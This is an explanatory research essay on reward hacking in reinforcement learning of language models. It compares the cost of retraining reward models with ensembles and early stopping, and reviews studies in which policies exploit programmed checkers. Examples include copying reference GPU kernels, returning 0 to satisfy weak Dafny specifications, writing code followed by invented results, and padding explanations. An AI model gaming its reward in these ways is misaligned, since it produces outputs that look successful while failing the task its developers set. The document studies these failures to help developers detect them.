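Pooling the data from every round worked best, but it makes each retraining more expensive than the last. If DeepSeek had collected 66,000 new pairs every 400 steps and retrained from scratch on everything so far, the 26 reward models together would have processed 351 times as much data as the first ($1 + 2 + \dots + 26 = 351$). At 5,000 tokens per response, that would cost about $1 million, five times as much as R1-Zero. Training on a fixed-size sample from all the rounds would avoid this growth, and in the simulation it did slightly better than using only the newest data.

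Another drawback of the safest version was that it restarted the policy from the fine-tuned model in every round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead, the policy became overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the old starting point and the trained policy gave steady improvement, but couldn't fix the runs that had gone badly wrong.

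Restarting training is cheap with a 410-million-parameter policy, but four full runs of R1-Zero would cost about $800,000, mostly to repeat training that DeepSeek had already paid for. A developer would therefore want to correct the reward before the policy learns to rely on the exploit.

### Updating the verifier at every step

Throughout training, *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated its reward model, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that was given the reference answer. For each question, the policy wrote 16 solutions, and a program picked out ones with the right answer. Another language model rewrote one of these to reach a wrong answer, and the program checked that the new answer was wrong. The verifier was then trained to score the original above the rewritten version.

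This program, like the ones Huang and colleagues tested, rejected many right answers but rarely accepted a wrong one. In a test, 96% of the answers it accepted were right, so the answers it accepts make good training examples.

The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks. For the fixed verifier with Qwen, Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.9, but the five individual scores they list average 29.2.

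| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Program | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed verifier | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Verifier updated during training | 58.0 | 42.7 |

Around step 120 of the Qwen run, the fixed verifier's reward jumped to nearly 1 while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52%. The runs with the program and the updated verifier kept improving. This evidence passes three of the four checks, but without sample outputs we can't tell what the policy was exploiting.

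Updating the verifier clearly prevented the collapse, but it is less clear why. Hong and colleagues say the verifier adapts as the policy changes and closes off exploits. However, the wrong answers in the verifier's training pairs were rewritten solutions, not the policy's own exploits. The same extra training might have helped just as much before the run, but they didn't test this. The verifier's accuracy on a fixed test stayed near 89.7% during the updates, so that test would not have revealed the improvement.

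Hong and colleagues list computation as a limitation but don't measure it. Their design suggests that the extra computation is modest. For every 16 solutions that the policy trains on, the verifier trains on two and another model writes at least one. If all the models and solutions are the same size, then by the rule of thumb, retraining adds about 7% to the computation of a run with a fixed verifier.

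The benefit over the program was also only half a point for each model. Because the method needs that program to choose good examples, a developer could use the method for mathematics but not for fiction.

### What developers have done since

Moonshot AI tried to extend the benefit to tasks that a program can't check. During Kimi K2's training, the model acted as a critic of its own answers to open-ended requests, and Moonshot AI kept updating the critic with results from tasks with verifiable answers. These labels are cheap, but a critic that gets better at recognising correct mathematics may still overrate a flattering essay.

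DeepSeek itself later retrained a neural scorer repeatedly for mathematical proofs, which it had left out of R1's training. Ten months after the R1 preprint, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) described a model that writes proofs and a learned verifier that finds faults in them. DeepSeek alternated between improving the verifier and using it to train the proof writer. It also checked whether the faults the verifier reported were real. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek used more computation on verification to label them without human annotators.

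The resulting model did well on competition mathematics, which shows that repeated retraining wasn't too expensive for DeepSeek on a reasoning task, though it doesn't show that the proof writer never exploited the verifier. Unlike with R1-Zero, no program could check these proofs, so DeepSeek had no less expensive way to get what retraining offered.

### Are ensembles or early stopping cheaper?

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. If three give an answer 0.9 and a fourth gives it 0.2, the mean is 0.73 but the minimum is 0.2. Using the minimum means an exploit must score highly with every model, though it doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that using a larger reward model instead isn't always feasible.

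In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, averaging the scores of the reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one alone. These ensembles worked better when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. By the fourth round, they came close to the results from pooling all the data.

For large models, an ensemble may cost more than retraining. Scoring alone would add about $160,000 to R1-Zero's cost with four reward models the size of R1, compared with $40,000 for one. The extra $120,000 is more than the estimated $78,000 cost of training 26 reward models on responses of 5,000 tokens. Averaging the models' weights into a single network avoids the extra scoring, and in the simulation it performed about as well as averaging their scores.

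Early stopping takes even fewer resources, and a KL penalty can have a similar effect. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen policy with the fixed verifier reached about 58% on MATH-500 before it collapsed, and the policy with the updated verifier finished at 58.05%. Stopping the first run before the collapse would have given nearly the same result on that benchmark without retraining, but the developer would need an independent measure of accuracy to know when to stop.

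Stopping early is less attractive when a long run is still producing gains. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length. Stopping after a few hundred steps would have missed most of that improvement.

### Prohibitive, inconvenient or unmeasured?

DeepSeek hasn't shown that retraining would have been prohibitively expensive. By its own figures, retraining a model like the helpfulness scorer once would have cost little, and retraining it every 400 steps would have been inconvenient but affordable for a company that spent $202,000 on R1-Zero. Retraining could cost several times as much as the original run if the reward model needed millions of long solutions, if each retraining used all the earlier data, or if the policy had to restart each time. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell which of these would have applied,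 because it hasn't published a trial of a reasoning reward model in R1-Zero's setting.

Even a modest cost was a reasonable objection in that setting, because DeepSeek had an answer checker that never needed retraining.

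## Do rule-based rewards avoid the same decline in long runs?

An answer checker that never needs retraining is a better choice than a learned reward model only if policies don't exploit it too. *What Broke & Why*, Verma's book about failed runs, recommends programmed rewards wherever possible, partly because flattery can raise a policy's score from a learned scorer but not from a test suite. Yet the run in that book where accuracy fell as the reward rose used a programmed reward. If a program measures the wrong thing, a policy can score well on it without flattery.

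### Copying the reference program

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in neural networks. Each task came with a working version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the model had to write a faster one. A kernel that gave wrong results earned nothing. A correct one earned

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

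where $T$ is the running time. A correct kernel that runs half as fast as the reference therefore earns 0.8. A copy of the reference is always correct and runs at the reference's speed, so it earns about 1.3.

Small models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often copied the reference, sometimes wrapping it in error-handling code. GRPO reinforced this copying. Baronio and colleagues sampled 16 answers per task. If a copy is the only answer to earn a reward, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, however small the reward.

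Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable model, QwQ-32B, but it also found a shortcut. On tasks that combined several operations, it rewrote the simple ones and left the ones that needed the most computation in PyTorch. They responded by giving zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operators. When the reward is a known formula, developers can work out why cheating earns a high reward and add a rule against it, which is much harder when the reward comes from a neural network.

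The copied code is a clear exploit, but Baronio and colleagues don't report how often it occurred or show that real performance fell. The small models could rarely write a correct kernel before training, so their performance had little room to fall. The final run also lasted only 40 steps. Longer training produced repetitive nonsense, but this looks like instability rather than hacking, because changing the loss and limiting gradients more tightly delayed it until step 100.

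### When the policy overfits its training problems

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) used a much stricter program to score code. In the programming language Dafny, a specification defines what the code must do, and a verifier tries to prove that the code does it. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 tasks and kept 265 others for validation. Code that passed the verifier earned a reward of 1, code that only compiled earned 0.1, and code that weakened the specification earned nothing.

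| Training step | Reward on training tasks | Reward on validation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not reported | 0.022 |
| 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

From step 430 to step 500, reward rises in one column and falls in the other. Tan reads the fall as overfitting, which is plausible because the policy had practised on each training task about 13 times by then. The pattern also resembles overoptimization, but both columns use the same reward, so neither is an independent check on it. A general trick for satisfying the verifier would raise both.

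The fall may also be partly due to chance. With 265 tasks, each validation score has a standard error of about three percentage points, and 0.581 was the highest score among roughly 100 checkpoints.

A developer can tell these failures apart by measuring three things:

| Failure | Reward on training problems | Same reward on new problems | Independent measure on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Rises | Falls | Falls |
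| Exploiting the reward | Rises | Usually rises | Falls |
| Broken training | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Tan did find hacking, but it contributed to the earlier rise in validation reward, not the later fall. One specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the policy called it. These tricks work on any new task with the same flaw. Tan examined outputs for only five validation tasks, so we can't tell how much of the rise to 0.581 came from such tricks.

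Tan then filtered out tasks with weak or leaky specifications and trained on the rest. Validation reward reached 0.247 before dropping to 0.097, and training reward fell from 0.197 to 0.090 over the same steps. This run doesn't show hacking by the first check, because the proxy reward fell too.

### Planting errors in an exact checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters for up to 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They ruled out overfitting by giving the models new problems at every step. With an exact checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then planted errors in the checker and trained again.

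Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. The same was true when the checker consistently rejected right answers in a common format. In an extreme test, it rejected every answer in English, and the smaller model switched to Chinese and still improved.

Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage to accuracy. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off below the control's. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. That run passes all four checks, and its reward came from a program. The researchers planted the flaw, though, so we can't infer from it how often real programs contain such flaws.

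The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. In another test, the checker accepted answers close to the right one. Accepting close answers on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results. In tests with trigger phrases, the outcome depended on how often the policy already used the phrase and whether answers containing it tended to be right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also found that the starting frequency matters. When exploits were common at the start, the verifier came to accept more answers while fewer were correct. When exploits were rare, this didn't happen during the recorded run.

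### Generous errors and harsh errors

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared several weakened checkers on one task. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, and a program could compute exactly which ones determined the decision.

The exact reward combines precision $P$ (the share of cited features that mattered) and recall $R$ (how fully the explanation covers the reason for the decision) as $2PR/(P+R)$, with penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. If three features mattered, an explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1, while one that also cites five irrelevant features has a precision of 0.375 and scores 0.55. A weakened checker that tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision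 gives both explanations full marks.

Before this training, the model's true reward was 0.731. The table shows its true reward after 150 steps, with two figures where the researchers ran two seeds.

| Reward used in training | Its error | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Are the cited features enough? | Generous: ignores padding | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Generous: ignores padding | 0.692 |
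| Is the decision right? | Generous: ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Each feature misread 15% of the time | Mostly harsh | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checker with one rule missing | Harsh, but ranks explanations well | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | Slightly harsh, and ranks explanations well | 0.865 |

With the first weakened checker, the proxy reward ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5. The controls trained with the exact checker improved, so the decline is good evidence that the policy hacked a programmed reward.

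The checker with a missing rule scored explanations about 0.3 too low but did no measurable harm. It still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and this training method, like GRPO, isn't affected by a constant shift in the scores.

Training against the language model also did no harm, although training against several of the programs did. But the language model only picked out which features an explanation cited, and a program calculated the score. It was also more accurate than the worst programs, and the researchers trained against it only once. The result shows that a neural network can safely do part of a scorer's work, but it doesn't show that learned rewards are as safe as programmed ones.

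Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage, compared with exact-reward training, as

$$\text{damage} \approx k\,s\,u$$

where $s$ is how often the checker prefers the worse of two explanations and $u$ is the share of training steps in which scores differ within a group. The fitted value of $k$ was 1.81 for generous checkers and 0.77 for harsh ones. With $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.6$, a generous checker would cost about 0.22 and a harsh one 0.09.

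The researchers got different numbers when they repeated the work with different software and models. The first weakened checker did damage in all ten repeat runs, but only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Generous checkers again did more damage than harsh ones, although the size of the difference was very uncertain.

The difference makes sense because a policy can keep collecting reward for an answer that the checker overrates, but it can often avoid answers that the checker underrates. This may also explain why answer checkers work well in mathematics, where the programs that Huang and colleagues tested erred mostly by underrating answers. R1-Zero's long run may therefore have succeeded more because its checker made mostly this kind of error than because the checker was not a neural network.

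Other programs reward answers that don't deserve it. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones, using a programmed reward that strongly favoured refusals. The smallest model's reward rose while the quality of its answers, as rated by a larger model, fell by about one point out of ten. When the reward also included a keyword match with a reference answer, quality rose on average at every model size. But a further keyword check, meant to reward visual evidence, raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 25.5% to 27.7%. Yao and colleagues also found that using a model to judge the evidence reduced hacking on a separate task about charts.

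### Rubrics and errors among the best answers

For open-ended tasks, some developers combine fixed rules with a learned judge. They write a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's errors matter most among the highest-scoring answers. In their simplified model, the quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward gives some answers each other's scores. The average quality after training is then

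$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with score $u$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization, and the exponential puts most of the weight on the top scores. The formula gives these averages:

| $\beta$ | Correct ranking | Worst half in reverse order | Best half in reverse order |
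|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (no training) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Reversing the scores for the worst half of answers hardly matters, because the trained policy rarely gives those answers, but reversing them for the best half makes quality rise and then fall, as in the early overoptimization experiments. The calculation is the same whether a program or a neural network produced the scores.

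Rubrics were less accurate at comparing good answers. Zhang and colleagues tested how often initial rubrics written by GPT-4.1 matched that model's own preferences between two answers. They matched on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% from a stronger one, with ties counted as errors. The researchers then showed GPT-4.1 pairs of excellent answers and had it add criteria that distinguished them. After four rounds, agreement on the stronger model's answers rose to 49.2%.

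Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base for longer on medical and financial questions. The policy's win rate and benchmark scores peaked early and fell rapidly with the initial rubrics, but the decline came much later with rubrics refined on diverse excellent answers. This is good evidence that a more accurate reward delays the decline. However, they plot quality rather than the training reward, so the first check remains unresolved.

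The model that applies the rubric also matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a grader that agreed with a panel of reference judges 76–82% of the time with one that agreed 92% of the time. The policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200, while the policy trained with the stronger one was still improving when training ended. With the weaker grader, using a larger policy didn't help. At all three sizes tested, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points, from around 39%.

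### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of using a learned reward. *SeekJudge* (2026) comes close. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on computer tasks for 75 steps, using three learned judges and a rule-based reward in separate runs. In the judge runs, the pass rate measured by the judge rose 4.2, 25.0 and 2.9 percentage points more than the pass rate measured by the rules. But the rules were also the independent measure, so the gap in the rule-based run was zero by definition, and the comparison would miss any exploit of the rules themselves. The rewards also differed in accuracy, as they did in the Tülu 3 comparison, where the learned score measured general chat quality.

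A fair experiment would train the same policy on the same new problems for the same number of steps, with learned rewards in some runs and programmed rewards in others. The two kinds of reward would accept wrong answers equally often and reject right answers equally often, and an exact checker would record true accuracy throughout. Because Egashira and colleagues found that error rates alone don't predict the outcome, the experiment would need several rewards of each kind, with different patterns of error. It would also need runs much longer than the 75 to 500 steps in most of these studies.

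Evaluations would also have to give the compared models the same number of attempts, the same prompts and the same test versions. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that several widely cited gains shrank or disappeared under those conditions.

If the learned rewards still failed more often, that would be evidence that they carry a special risk. If both kinds failed about equally often, inaccurate scoring would be the better explanation. However, researchers could match the error rates only at the start of training, because each policy would then move towards different answers and expose different errors.
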